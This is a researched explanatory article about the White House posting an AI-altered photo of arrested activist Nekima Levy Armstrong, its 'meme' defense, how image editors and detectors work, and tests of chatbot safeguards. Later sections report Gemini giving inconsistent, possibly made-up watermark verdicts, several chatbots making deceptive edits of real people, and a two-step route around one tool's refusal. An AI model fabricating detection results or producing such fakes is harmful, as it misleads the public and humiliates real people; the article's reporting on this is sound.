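# The White House's altered arrest photo and its "memes will continue" defense

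## The church protest, the arrest and the people involved

On 22 January 2026, the official White House account on X posted an altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney whom federal agents had arrested in Minnesota that morning. The altered photograph shows her in tears. Her expression is neutral in the version that Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, had already posted from her own account. When people objected, Kaelan Dorr, a deputy communications director at the White House, replied on X that "the memes will continue." On 27 January, Huamani (2026) reported misinformation researchers' objections for the Associated Press in *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'*. One of the researchers, David Rand of Cornell University, questioned the word "meme" itself.

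### The federal operation and the shootings

The arrest came seven weeks into Operation Metro Surge, a federal campaign to find and deport people living in Minnesota without legal immigration status. Most of the officers came from two agencies of the Department of Homeland Security: Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, and Customs and Border Protection, which includes the Border Patrol and normally works at and near the borders. On 6 January the department announced that it was sending 2,000 agents to Minneapolis and St. Paul in what it called the largest immigration enforcement operation ever. By the end of the month, about 3,000 officers from the two agencies were taking part. Thousands of residents protested. Axios' *Federal agents arrest activists over church ICE protest* (2026) called the arrests of Levy Armstrong and a fellow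 organizer "a new front" in the administration's conflict with the state.

On 7 January, fifteen days before the arrest, an ICE officer in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old mother of three, in her car. Administration officials said the officer had acted in self-defense and accused Good of "an act of domestic terrorism." The Justice Department declined to open a civil rights investigation into her death. *3 people involved in Minnesota church protest are arrested* (Durkin Richer and Dell'Orto, 2026) contrasts that decision with how quickly the department opened a civil rights investigation into the church protest. On 14 January, a week after Good's death, federal agents shot and wounded a man, Julio Cesar Sosa Celis.

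Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse who was also 37, died on 24 January, two days after the arrest and the White House post. Two Customs and Border Protection officers shot him on a Minneapolis street. His death played no part in the protest, the arrest or the making of the picture, but Huamani's story appeared three days after it, and anger over the killing affected the reception. One sentence of that story attributes the killings of both Good and Pretti to the Border Patrol, although an ICE officer shot Good, a fact given further down in the story. The investigations of the January shootings were still open on 1 October, according to *Minneapolis ICE shootings* (Blume, 2026).

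### The protest at Cities Church

Cities Church is a Southern Baptist congregation on Summit Avenue in St. Paul. Its website listed David Easterwood among its pastors, and protesters said that he was also the acting director of ICE's field office in St. Paul. The evidence for this is good, though some early news stories treated it as the protesters' belief. Word&Way's *Protesters Disrupt Southern Baptist Church of Pastor Who Leads ICE Office* matched footage of Easterwood preaching in April 2025 with footage of him standing with Noem at a press conference that October and saying he was "proud" of the ICE team he led. He had also defended ICE's conduct in a lawsuit brought by Minnesotans arrested by agents while trying to observe the operation.

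On the morning of Sunday 18 January the protesters met in a supermarket parking lot. Much of what the public knows about the meeting comes from a livestream that *Affidavit in Support of a Criminal Complaint* quotes at length. Gerber, a special agent in the investigative branch of ICE, the agency the group was protesting against, wrote the affidavit to justify arrests. The quotations still carry weight because the people quoted were speaking to a camera. Levy Armstrong called the plan "Operation Pullup" and described it as "clandestine", meaning that the group would arrive somewhere unexpected and "disrupt business as usual." She told people who planned to go in early to sit apart and not to wear anything that marked them as activists. Chauntyll Allen, an elected member of the St. Paul School Board, led chants.

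At about 10:30 a group of 30 to 40 people entered the church during the service. A woman interrupted the sermon with "Excuse me, pastor," and the group began to chant "ICE out" and "Justice for Renee Good." A few blew whistles, which people in several cities had been using to warn their neighbors of ICE agents. The lead pastor, Jonathan Parnell, was leading the service, not Easterwood, and he shouted back, "Shame on you! This is a house of God!" After a quarter of an hour the church's musicians started to play and some of the congregation sang as the chanting continued. Word&Way reported that the protesters were inside for at least 23 minutes. Two journalists, the former CNN anchor Don Lemon and the independent reporter Georgia Fort, followed the protesters in.

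In the church's statement, *A Response to the Disruption of Our January 18 Worship Service*, Parnell wrote that "agitators" had accosted members of the congregation and frightened children, and he called their conduct "shameful, unlawful." He said that the church welcomed respectful dialogue but that neither Scripture nor American law protected the invasion of a service. One parishioner told federal agents that protesters filled the center of the sanctuary, making it nearly impossible to get out, and that others blocked the stairs to the childcare rooms, so parents could not reach their children. Another, who was there with his wife and children, recalled thinking that this was what a mass shooting would feel like. His wife slipped as she ran from a side door and broke her arm.

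The protesters described their demonstration as peaceful and aimed at Easterwood's two jobs. Levy Armstrong, a lawyer and ordained minister, told reporters on 20 January that Easterwood should resign as pastor. She called his double role a "fundamental moral conflict," saying nobody could lead a congregation while directing an agency "whose actions have cost lives." Outside the church on the day of the protest, she had compared it to Jesus overturning the tables in the temple. In a Facebook post reported by Sahan Journal, a Minnesota newsroom, Allen wrote that the authorities were treating peaceful protest as a crime while ignoring violence by ICE.

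Both sides agree that the group set out to interrupt a service and did so. They disagree about whether the protesters threatened anyone and whether they kept people from leaving, and the federal charges depend on those points. Like the administration's supporters, the office of Minnesota's Democratic governor, Tim Walz, disapproved of the protest, saying that "he in no way supports interrupting a place of worship" (The Minnesota Star Tribune, *St. Paul church considers legal action against anti-ICE activists who disrupted service*, 2026). After reading the later indictment closely, Bower, Columbus and Edwards (2026) wrote in *Minnesota FACE Off* that one could fairly call the protest disruptive and disrespectful, and perhaps a trespass under state or local law, but that the federal charges looked "like overreach at best."

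### The arrest and the charge

Levy Armstrong was well known in Minnesota before the church protest. She taught law at the University of St. Thomas in Minneapolis until 2016, led the city's NAACP branch, and ran for mayor in 2017. She also helped lead local protests after police killed Jamar Clark, Philando Castile and George Floyd.

Levy Armstrong's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, told Sahan Journal that he had tried to arrange her surrender, but prosecutors preferred to send agents. According to News From The States' *Federal agents arrested the wrong Black woman* (2026), the agents first tackled the wrong person, Satara Strong-Allen, left her with a concussion and held her for hours. Strong-Allen is fifteen years younger than Levy Armstrong and about six inches shorter.

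Agents arrested Levy Armstrong on Thursday 22 January, while her husband and one of the agents filmed. Brook and Raza (2026) transcribed her exchange with the agent in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*. She asked him why he was recording and asked him to stop. He answered, "It's not going to be on Twitter," and then said, "We don't want to create a false narrative." Noem and the White House both posted a picture of the arrest on X, formerly Twitter, that same day.

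Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the arrest, also on X, and wrote in capitals that the government did not tolerate "ATTACKS ON PLACES OF WORSHIP." She then announced Allen's arrest, and FBI Director Kash Patel announced that of a third protester, William Kelly. Kushner, speaking for his client, argued that Bondi and Noem had called for the arrests so they could celebrate them on social media. The posts do not prove that motive, but they do show that officials publicized this arrest from the start. The heads of two departments, the FBI director and the White House all posted about the arrests on the same day.

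The charge was conspiracy against rights, under an 1870 law that Congress passed to stop organized violence against Black citizens after the Civil War. The law forbids two or more people to conspire to "injure, oppress, threaten, or intimidate" anyone exercising a federal right, in this case the right to worship freely in a church. The maximum penalty was ten years in prison. Prosecutors had sought a second charge under the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances (FACE) Act, a 1994 law best known for protecting abortion clinics, which also forbids force, threats and physical obstruction at places of worship. Magistrate Judge Douglas Micko crossed out that charge on the arrest warrants and wrote that there was no probable cause for it, according to *3 arrested after St. Paul church protest released from jail* (Gottfried, 2026).

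The government also asked to keep Levy Armstrong and Allen in custody, arguing in part that they were charged with a crime of violence. Judge Laura Provinzino refused on 23 January. In her order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Detention Hearing or Bail Required for Two Women* (2026), she wrote that a person can commit the charged offense without physical force, so it does not count as a crime of violence under the bail statute. She called the evidence that the two women might flee "simply speculative." They left jail that afternoon.

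The day before the ruling, the White House had posted its picture with a caption saying that Levy Armstrong had been arrested "for orchestrating church riots in Minnesota." When the post went up, she was still in custody, nobody had charged her with riot, and no court had heard any evidence about her guilt. The case has still not gone to trial. It grew to 38 defendants, all of whom had pleaded not guilty by November 2026, according to MPR News' *Cities Church defendants head to court to challenge charges* (2026).

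### The accounts and the officials

The two most important accounts on X were Noem's and the White House's. Noem, who then ran the department that includes ICE, posted the photograph with the neutral expression. Members of ICE's investigative branch were among the arresting agents, so her post came from a source close to the event. The White House account, which is the official account of the president's office and has a very large audience, posted the version with tears. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* described the tone of the White House's social media pages as "combative, flippant."

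Two officials responded to criticism of the picture. Dorr, who helps shape the White House's public messaging as deputy communications director, wrote the post about memes. Abigail Jackson, a deputy press secretary who works with reporters, shared a post that mocked the criticism. Both spoke for the administration as part of their jobs, so their replies are hard to dismiss as private jokes by junior staff.

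### Meme, altered image and generated image

A *meme* is an image or phrase that people copy, vary and share online, usually as a joke that insiders recognize. One familiar example is a stock photograph of a man turning to stare at a passing woman while his girlfriend glares at him. People label the three figures (for instance, as a student, a video game and his homework) and share the result. People who know the joke don't take it for news about the couple, but someone who has never seen it may have no idea what it means, a point Huamani makes about memes in general.

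An *altered image* is a real photograph that someone has changed, by hand or with an AI tool, so that it shows something the camera did not record. In the White House's picture of Levy Armstrong, for example, the camera recorded her hands behind her back and the person with a badge beside her, but not the tears.

A *generated image* is a picture made wholly by an AI model and not based on any single photograph. Video can be generated too. After Good's death, several AI-generated clips spread online showing women driving away from ICE officers who had told them to stop.

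"Altered" and "generated" describe how someone made a picture, while "meme" describes what people do with it afterward. An AI-generated cartoon can also be a meme, and an altered news photograph can become one if enough people copy and play with it. Calling a picture a meme therefore does not determine whether viewers will take it for a record of a real event.

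## How the photograph was altered and how the change was found

Bondi announced the arrest at 9:28 a.m. Eastern time. At 10:21 Noem's account posted the photograph in which Levy Armstrong looks calm, and 33 minutes later, at 10:54, the White House account posted the version in which she sobs. Anyone who followed both accounts could then compare the pictures. *FACT FOCUS*, an Associated Press fact check in the San Mateo Daily Journal, gives all three times. *Fact Check* (Thompson, 2026), on the fact-checking website Lead Stories, gives the same times for the two pictures.

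### From the post to the confirmation

People soon questioned the photo, and Mediaite's *The White House Confirms It Altered Photo of Arrested Protester* collected some of the early reactions. Anna Bower, an editor at the legal publication Lawfare, asked the White House and its press secretary whether the photo had been digitally altered, since Noem's version did not show the defendant crying. Accounts friendly to the White House noticed too. InsiderWire, which bills itself as "News for Patriots by Patriots," wrote "Great job!" and then asked why the White House had used an AI photo. Dupré's *White House Uses AI to Alter Protester’s Face So That She’s Sobbing* reports that at 1:14 p.m. the journalist Drew Harwell told his followers on Bluesky, a rival to X, that the White House had edited the picture.

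Dorr posted his line about memes at 1:51 p.m., just under three hours after the White House post. (This time comes from the post's ID number, which encodes when it was posted.) Thompson had emailed the press office to ask whether it had altered the photo and, if so, why. Dorr replied by quoting his own post. CNN's fact-checker, Daniel Dale, asked for comment and got a link to the same post. Dale reported that the White House had "confirmed its official X account posted a fake image."

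"Confirmed" is a fair but slightly generous word. When reporters asked about an alteration, officials called the picture a meme, which is hard to read as anything but an admission. But they did not say what had been changed or how. A spokesperson assured NOTUS that some other pictures, of detainees whom Trump had presented to the press that Monday, "were not digitally altered," but gave no such assurance about this one.

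By the next day, the post carried a Community Note, a correction written and rated by X users. It described the image as "digitally altered" and pointed out that the White House had added no disclaimer, according to PetaPixel's *The White House Publishes Manipulated Photo of Protester Being Arrested* (2026). The picture was still online on Friday afternoon, according to IBTimes UK's *The White House Got Caught Photoshopping Tears Onto An Activist's Face* (2026).

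Levy Armstrong released her husband's video of the arrest that same Friday. It runs more than seven minutes and shows agents handcuffing her and leading her into a government vehicle. Brook and Raza reported that she does not appear to cry at any point. Kushner, her lawyer, said he had been there and that "there was no one crying."

### What differs between the two pictures

Thompson and Dupré both went over the pictures in detail. Their descriptions, with the observation about skin that several other people made, come to this:

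| Feature | Noem's post, 10:21 | White House post, 10:54 |
|---|---|---|
| Expression | Composed, mouth closed | Anguished, mouth open, brows furrowed |
| Tears | None | Streaming down her cheeks |
| Lipstick | Bright pink | Gone |
| Skin | Lighter | Darker |
| Her body, the agent, the background | As photographed | The same |
| Pixelated blur over the agent's face | Present | The same |
| Text across the picture | None | "ARRESTED," the accusation and the White House's name |
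| Notice of alteration | None needed | None |

The White House's 10:54 post made nearly the same accusation as Noem's. Noem wrote that Levy Armstrong had "played a key role in orchestrating the Church Riots" and cited the section of federal law behind the charge. The White House dropped the citation and put "church riots" across the picture in capitals. The new elements were the altered face and the label "far-left agitator." The text of the post repeated, word for word, Bondi's sentence from that morning about attacks on places of worship.

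Nothing on the picture or in the post indicated the edit. NOTUS wrote that the image was highly realistic, and the change was apparent only to someone who could compare the two versions.

### How an AI editor changes one face

An instruction-based image editor is a program that takes a photograph and a sentence in ordinary language, and returns a new version of the photograph. The user does not have to outline the face, paint anything or know any editing software. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbots of Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, all offer one inside the chat window. The companies publish little about the inner workings of their current products, but a common design goes like this:

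1. The program compresses the photograph into a much smaller grid of numbers, in which each cell summarizes the colors, edges and textures of one small patch. It turns the instruction into numbers as well.
2. It fills a second grid of the same size with random numbers. As a picture, this grid would look like the static on an old television.
3. A neural network takes in the static, the compressed photograph and the instruction together, and estimates how much of each number in the static is noise. The program subtracts a little of that noise and runs the network again on the result. After some number of rounds, often a few dozen, a clean picture is left.
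4. The program expands the finished grid back into full-size pixels.

The background survives because of how developers train the network. They give it a huge number of examples, each made up of a picture, an instruction and the same picture with the instruction carried out. Most of the picture stays the same in most of these examples, so the network learns that the best estimate for any patch the instruction doesn't concern is a copy of the original. When the instruction is to make a person cry, the network applies this to the curtain and the badge, but fills in the eyes, cheeks and mouth using what it has learned from many pictures of crying faces.

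Some editors let the developer or user set how heavily the photograph weighs against the instruction. If the photograph weighs too much, the face barely changes, and if the instruction weighs too much, the background starts to drift. Other editors use a mask, an outline of the region to change, and paste the original pixels back everywhere outside it. Without a mask the rest of the picture is only nearly intact, because the network has redrawn all of it. Small lettering may come out slightly wrong, and colors or brightness may shift. (Some newer systems build the picture one patch after another, much as a chatbot writes one word after another, but they also learn to copy whatever the instruction leaves alone.)

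The missing lipstick suggests that an AI editor was used. Someone painting tears onto Noem's photograph by hand would have had no reason to remove the lipstick, but a program that opens a closed mouth has to generate new lips and teeth, and can easily lose the original lip color. This doesn't prove that AI was used, since a patient person with older software could have pasted in a mouth from another photograph.

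The most serious complaint about the picture is that the alteration was racist. "They darkened my skin, exaggerated my features, and had me looking hysterical," Levy Armstrong said in IBTimes UK's *ICE Protester Defamed by White House with AI-Generated Photo*. She compared the result to the racist propaganda of the Jim Crow era. The Guardian and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also noticed the darker skin. EFF recalled the criticism of Time magazine in 1994 for darkening O.J. Simpson's face on its cover, and argued that the only reason to darken an arrested person's skin is to play on racial stereotypes.

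That argument assumes somebody chose to darken her skin. An AI editor can change skin tone without being told to, as a side effect of redrawing the face. Measuring whether the curtain and the agent's shirt also darkened could help show whether the change affected the whole picture or came from the edit of her face. Even then, one would have to run a plain request for tears many times, on several tools, to see how often it also darkens skin. Whatever the cause, the White House published the darker picture when it had Noem's lighter one available.

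### Proving the change

The simplest proof did not require AI. Thompson took screenshots of the two posts and loaded them into InVID WeVerify, a browser plug-in for checking images, which overlaid them and made a short animation that flips between them. Only the parts that differ appear to move.

The Associated Press used the same reasoning to rule out the possibility that a photographer had taken two pictures a few moments apart and Levy Armstrong had started to cry in between. In both pictures, the agent's badge hangs in the same position and the same lights shine through the curtain to the left of her head. People who were walking would not have held exactly the same pose in two separate shots.

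The blur over the agent's face is even better evidence, because somebody added it after the photograph was taken and Thompson found it unchanged in the White House version. Both pictures therefore come from one already blurred file. Whoever added tears to Levy Armstrong's face started from Noem's post or the prepared file behind it, not from the raw photograph. If the White House had the prepared file before Noem posted it, the edit could have begun earlier, so the 33 minutes between the posts are not a reliable measure of how long it took.

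An overlay can show that two pictures differ, but not which one is accurate. The other evidence all supports Noem's version, which came first and agrees with the husband's video and Kushner's account. The officials who had the most to gain from real tears never claimed the tears were real.

The New York Times also ran both pictures through a detector from Resemble.AI, according to EFF, which quoted the newspaper's analysis. The software rated Noem's image as real and found signs of manipulation in the White House's. Noem's picture served as a control. Both pictures had the same people, room and light, so a difference in the results has to come from what someone did to the file afterward. But the White House had also put large lettering over its version, so a general finding of "manipulation" does not by itself show that the face was changed.

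The Times then asked Gemini and Grok to alter Noem's photograph, and each produced an image nearly identical to the White House's. So anyone with access to a popular chatbot could have made the picture. Because the two results were so similar, the experiment doesn't show which chatbot was used.

### The search for the tool and its user

For a few hours on 22 January, it seemed that Google's AI had been used to alter the photograph. Google embeds a hidden watermark called SynthID in images that its AI products make or edit, and tells people to use Gemini to check pictures. Reporters at The Intercept uploaded three files: the White House image, a cropped and re-encoded copy, and Noem's photograph. Gemini's output indicated that Google's AI had probably generated or modified all or part of the first two, and that Noem's appeared to be the original. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo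 With AI* (2026) reported this as a finding.

Google's spokesperson then said the company could not reproduce the result and asked the reporters to try again. This time Gemini did not mention SynthID. It called the White House image "an authentic photograph" and described the woman in it as stoic, which matches the other picture. Less than an hour later, the reporters ran the check a third time, and Gemini cited SynthID and answered that the image was not made with Google's AI. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) set out all three answers, and the outlet revised its first story and headline. Google offered no explanation. The reporters had not saved the exact wording of their first question, which made the discrepancy harder to trace.

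When asked about a watermark, Gemini gives its own account of the check, not the detector's reading. The "authentic photograph" answer suggests the chatbot can reply without running the check. So the first answer may have been a true detection that later attempts missed, a false alarm from the detector, or a sentence the chatbot made up. Outsiders had no easy way to test the file without going through Google. Many headlines from that week attribute the picture to AI, which is very probably right, but the evidence for Google's AI in particular is one answer out of three.

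Even less is known about who used the tool. The Intercept ran both pictures through several image search engines. The earliest copies it found of the original were in two posts by Noem, and the earliest copy of the altered image was in the White House's post. This makes it less likely that a staff member picked up a joke already going around among supporters. Someone outside the White House could still have made the image and sent it privately, because search engines don't cover private messages or email. Dupré asked the White House and the Department of Homeland Security whether generative AI had been involved, but neither had replied by the time her article appeared. Who edited the photograph, what instruction they typed and who approved the post all remain unknown.

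### Detection without an original

The alteration was easy to detect because the government had published both versions of the photograph. EFF wrote that if the administration had not released the retouched picture after Noem's, "we might not have known the reality of that arrest at all." That is slightly too strong, since the husband's video would still have raised doubts. But a defender of the picture could have replied that the tears came at a moment the video missed, and without Noem's photo to compare, no one could have used an overlay to disprove that.

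Without the original, a checker depends on software that looks for traces of editing. Developers train this software on large sets of real and AI-made images until it can tell them apart by small regularities in texture and noise. It returns a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as "fake." A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine photographs. Compression by social networks, screenshots and added text all weaken the traces. A photograph with one altered region can be harder to detect than a wholly generated image, because much of what the software examines may be genuine.

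When fakes are rare, even a good detector can be wrong about most of the pictures it flags. For example, a hypothetical detector might catch 90% of fakes and wrongly flag 5% of real photographs. In a batch of 1,000 pictures with 20 fakes, it would flag 18 fakes and 49 real photographs, so nearly three quarters of the flagged pictures would be real. This problem did not arise with the two arrest photographs, because comparing them had already shown that one was altered.

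Most people ask a chatbot rather than use a specialist detector, and chatbots are bad at this. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on videos from OpenAI's generator Sora. Without a visible watermark, the chatbots failed to identify 78% to 95% of them as AI-made, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Fail to Detect AI-Generated Videos, Enabling Misinformation Spread* (2026). Checking video is a different problem from checking a still photograph, but chatbots do poorly on stills too. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact recorded ChatGPT, Grok and two Gemini models accepting an AI-generated picture of the Earth as a real one from the Artemis II moon mission. Chatbots also have trouble with genuine news photographs. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven of them ten pictures by photojournalists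 to check, and concluded in the Columbia Journalism Review that such tools are often wrong when accuracy matters most.

Newer models have not fixed this. In a study from February to August 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, gave chatbots fake election images. Most of the chatbots failed to recognize the fakes, even when the same chatbot had made the image (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). The center tested chatbots again after a California law began to require digital labels in AI-generated images. The chatbots still failed, and most did not check for the labels (Ahmed, 2026, *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*).

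### Which chatbots will make such a picture

Developers can also try to prevent fakes by training chatbots to refuse to make them. Soon after the White House post, the technology site Gizmodo asked four chatbots to make the same edit. Gemini and ChatGPT complied, while Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude refused, according to a summary in Particle.news' *White House Defends AI-Altered Photo of Activist, Raising Misinformation and Accountability Fears*. Grok also complied when the Times tested it, so three of the five chatbots complied in all. Claude's refusal is weaker evidence of a safeguard than Copilot's, because Anthropic had not built an image generator into Claude. The two refusals did little to protect Levy Armstrong, since anyone who is refused can try another chatbot.

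Other tests suggest that at least one of these products usually complied. NewsGuard gave Nano Banana Pro, the image model inside Gemini, 30 false claims that had spread in October and November 2025, and reported that it made a picture for all 30 on the first attempt. In 2025 the Tow Center asked six generators for images of fifteen politicians, technology executives and other public figures at a protest. Writing in the Columbia Journalism Review, it described the companies' restrictions on depicting real people as a "patchwork".

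The Brennan Center tested six image generators in the spring of 2026, and all six produced fake election material, including realistic scenes of ballot fraud and an official-looking government memo. Its researchers repeated the tests in October, two weeks before the midterm elections. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) found real improvement at only one company. According to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), two of the others had made convincing fakes easier to produce, and the rest had changed little.

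Only OpenAI improved. In the first round, the faster version of ChatGPT removed a "fictional" watermark from a fake Homeland Security memo when the researchers asked, but the slower version refused. By October, the faster version drew the memo as a cartoon and the slower one declined to make it. Gemini and Meta AI got worse. Gemini's images had become more realistic and no longer carried a visible watermark, though they still had a hidden one. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled.

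Some apparent refusals were also easy to undo. When asked for a scene of someone tampering with mail ballots, a tool from the video and image company Runway showed ordinary letters instead of ballots, so the image did not depict fraud. The researchers uploaded that image to Gemini and asked it to put the ballots back, which it did. This two-step case, described by Ahmed, is the closest of the center's tests to the arrest photo because it starts from an existing picture and changes the one detail on which the accusation depends. Most of the other tests asked for generated images of events that never took place.

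OpenAI's improvement may also be narrower than it looks. In late October, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator produced images spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The Brennan Center had mainly asked for images of ballots, documents and voting scenes, while NewsGuard asked about particular politicians. A safeguard that detects requests for images of election fraud may not stop a request to show a real person in a false and humiliating light, as somebody did to Levy Armstrong.

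## What the White House said and whether "meme" is a defense

Dorr shared the altered image again in a reply that opened with "YET AGAIN" and addressed "the people who feel the need to reflexively defend perpetrators of heinous crimes." He wrote, "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue," and thanked them for their attention to the matter, a phrase Trump often uses to end his own posts. AFP's *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026) quotes the whole post and treats it as a tacit admission of the edit.

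Jackson's post was shorter: "uM, eXCuSe mE??? iS tHAt DiGiTAlLy AlTeReD?!?!?!?!?!" The text comes from the Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*. Internet users mix capitals and small letters like this to repeat someone's words in a silly voice, so she was mocking the people who had asked whether the picture was real. She didn't answer them. (Jackson left the White House in mid-2026 for a Republican consulting firm, according to Atlanta Black Star's *‘Old Dementia Ridden Boss’*.)

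When CBS News asked whether someone had altered the photo, the White House press office replied with a link to Dorr's post, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. The office also referred CNN, Lead Stories, AFP and The Intercept to the post. The Daily Beast asked a further question about the alteration and got no reply. Vice President JD Vance reposted the altered picture from his own account.

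Two replies went a little further. A spokesperson emailed NOTUS that the White House account "often posts memes to effectively communicate our message." Tech Newsday's *White House confirms altered image of Minnesota protester shared as meme* (2026) reports that a senior official confirmed to NBC News that the image had been modified and called it a "meme." If that account is accurate, the official's confirmation was the plainest admission from anyone at the White House. None of the replies explained why the staff had wanted her to appear to be crying.

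### A reply first written for a cartoon

Dorr had used nearly the same words ten months earlier. In March 2025 the White House posted an AI-generated cartoon of a Dominican woman weeping as immigration officers arrested her, and critics called it cruel. Dorr said it was disappointing that people were more upset about a meme than about fentanyl, and ended with "The arrests will continue. The memes will continue." His colleague Alex Pfeiffer pointed out that the picture was "a drawing." Both replies appear in The Daily Beast's *How These White House Aides Twist Hit Memes Into MAGA Trolls*. By July the White House account was using the line about memes as a slogan, according to NPR's *What's behind the Trump administration's immigration memes?* (2025).

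The reply suited the cartoon much better than the photograph. As Pfeiffer said, the cartoon was obviously a drawing. The woman in it had actually cried, and she had been convicted of trafficking fentanyl, so Dorr could at least point to a proven crime. Levy Armstrong had not cried, and no court had convicted her of anything. She had been under arrest for a few hours when Dorr wrote about "perpetrators of heinous crimes."

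That phrase also changes the subject, because whether Levy Armstrong broke the law has no bearing on whether she cried. Someone can think she committed a crime and still object to a fake picture of her.

### The meme defense, step by step

No official laid out an argument for why the word "meme" should settle anything. Dorr's post may have been plain defiance. But the White House used it to answer reporters who asked whether a photograph was real, and it works as an answer only if something like this stands behind it:

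1. Memes are jokes.
2. A person who makes a joke is not making a factual claim.
3. The picture of Levy Armstrong is a meme.
4. So the White House made no factual claim about her, and the picture misled nobody.

David Rand, a professor of information science at Cornell, objected to the third step. In Huamani's story of 27 January 2026, he said that calling the picture a meme "certainly seems like an attempt to cast it as a joke," like the administration's earlier cartoons. He added, "This presumably aims to shield them from criticism for posting manipulated media." He also said that the purpose of sharing the arrest picture seemed "much more ambiguous" than that of sharing the cartoonish images.

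Rand was right to hedge the part about motive ("seems," "presumably"), because no one outside the White House knows what the staff intended. The timing gives his guess some support. For almost three hours after the picture went up, no official called it a joke or a meme, and officials used the word "meme" only after people had noticed the edit. But people who post memes hardly ever say so, since explaining a joke tends to spoil it. The timing is therefore consistent with either an excuse made up afterward or a joke that the staff expected their followers to get.

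His remark about ambiguity doesn't depend on anyone's motive. Viewers recognized the cartoon as a cartoon, but they could take the arrest picture as news or as mockery. Officials could benefit from both readings, because people who believed the picture saw a humiliated opponent, and officials could tell people who complained that they had missed the joke. AFP had described this pattern in spring 2025, in a story carried in The Guardian Nigeria's *Meme politics*: the White House's trolling is meant to shock people and also to be brushed off as a joke.

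### Are memes jokes?

ABC News' *The politics of memes* explains that many memes are funny or satirical but they don't have to be, though humor makes people more likely to share them. One of its examples is the scream that Democratic presidential candidate Howard Dean let out on the night of the 2004 Iowa caucuses. People copied and ridiculed the clip, and it became one of the first famous political memes. The footage was real, and it hurt Dean's campaign because viewers took it as evidence about him. So knowing that a picture is a meme isn't enough to tell whether to take it literally.

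White House officials have described their memes as more than jokes. "It's not engagement for engagement's sake," Dorr told The Hill in early 2025. "We're effectively communicating a message." Billy McLaughlin, who directed the White House's digital content, later wrote in a Fox News essay that the memes were "a frontline tool for shaping narratives," as quoted in The Loyola Phoenix's *Trump's Trojan Horse*. Some sympathetic commentators see the memes the same way. In The Blaze, a conservative outlet, the public relations executive Jeremy Knauff argued that educating the public is no longer enough and that lawmakers have to work more directly on public perception.

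A message doesn't have to be a factual claim. On Valentine's Day 2025, the White House posted a card with a rhyme telling people that if they came to the country illegally, "we'll deport you," and nothing in it was false. But officials who present their memes as a serious means of persuasion can't also expect people to disregard what the memes show.

### Was there a factual claim?

The second step of the argument holds for much satire, because satirists usually exaggerate so much that nobody takes them literally. Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the Daily Herald the example of a video Trump posted in 2025, in which he dumps feces on protesters from a fighter jet. Farid called it "tasteless and disturbing" but said it "was not designed to be deceptive." He put the picture of Levy Armstrong on "the deceptive side," because someone had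 clearly manipulated it and nobody had labeled it.

The arrest picture contains nothing absurd that would alert a viewer to the alteration, since people often do cry when agents handcuff them. Don Moynihan, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, said that the image "looks completely plausible" and that this subtlety took the White House into "new territory." The Associated Press checked the claim that an image shows Levy Armstrong crying while being arrested and rated it false, whereas the fighter jet would not need such a check. American defamation law uses a similar test for parody, based on whether a reasonable person could take it as stating actual facts.

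The rest of the post also makes the image hard to read as a joke. Levy Armstrong's name was correct, the arrest had happened that morning, the agent and the room were real, and the administration was making the accusation in earnest. To read the picture as a meme, a viewer would have had to take all of this literally and treat only her expression as a joke. Dupré made much the same point, writing that the White House had presented the image as a photo and that calling it a meme was "at best, disingenuous."

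Walter Scheirer of the University of Notre Dame offered a comparison more favorable to the White House. He told AFP that edited images of this sort are now commonplace in partisan politics and that one could think of them as "the contemporary version of newspaper political cartoons." The comparison has some merit, since cartoonists have long drawn their targets sobbing and rarely face demands for a correction. But readers can see that a cartoon is a drawing, while the White House's picture looked like the photograph that Noem had posted. Scheirer's own reservation was that he saw "a notable lack of decorum" when such images come from official channels.

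Some scholars would deny that a government's mockery of a person it has arrested counts as satire. At a journalism conference covered by the Knight Center, a satire researcher named Alonso said that satire confronts power, or "punches up," and that conservative politicians' use of memes is closer to appropriation. His distinction helps explain why the picture struck many people as bullying. It doesn't help much in judging whether the picture was deceptive, since a government could mock a powerless person in an obvious cartoon without deceiving anyone.

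### Was the picture a meme?

The picture was not yet a meme in the ordinary sense when the White House posted it. The Intercept's search suggested that people had not already been sharing it, and it didn't use a familiar format like "distracted boyfriend."

A defender could reply that the new picture continued an old joke. "Liberal tears" have been a stock gag on the American right for years, printed on mugs and T-shirts, and the White House had already posted the cartoon of the weeping woman. Followers who knew both might have seen the picture as the latest variation. EFF rejected any such reading, writing that the affair "isn't about 'owning the libs'," meaning the sport of making liberals angry. That dismissal seems too quick, because Jackson's post suggests that at least one official did find the anger funny.

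The problem with the meme defense is that supporters can enjoy the picture without knowing it is fake. Someone who believes Levy Armstrong really broke down can also find the picture funny, and may find it funnier for that reason. So the picture can work as a meme among the White House's followers and still mislead many of them about her arrest.

### Did it mislead nobody?

This last step doesn't follow even if everything before it is true, because whether a picture misleads people depends on what they come to believe, not on what the poster intended. X's counter showed about 2.5 million views by Thursday afternoon. A columnist for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) thought many people would assume the picture was accurate because it came from a verified account at the highest level of government.

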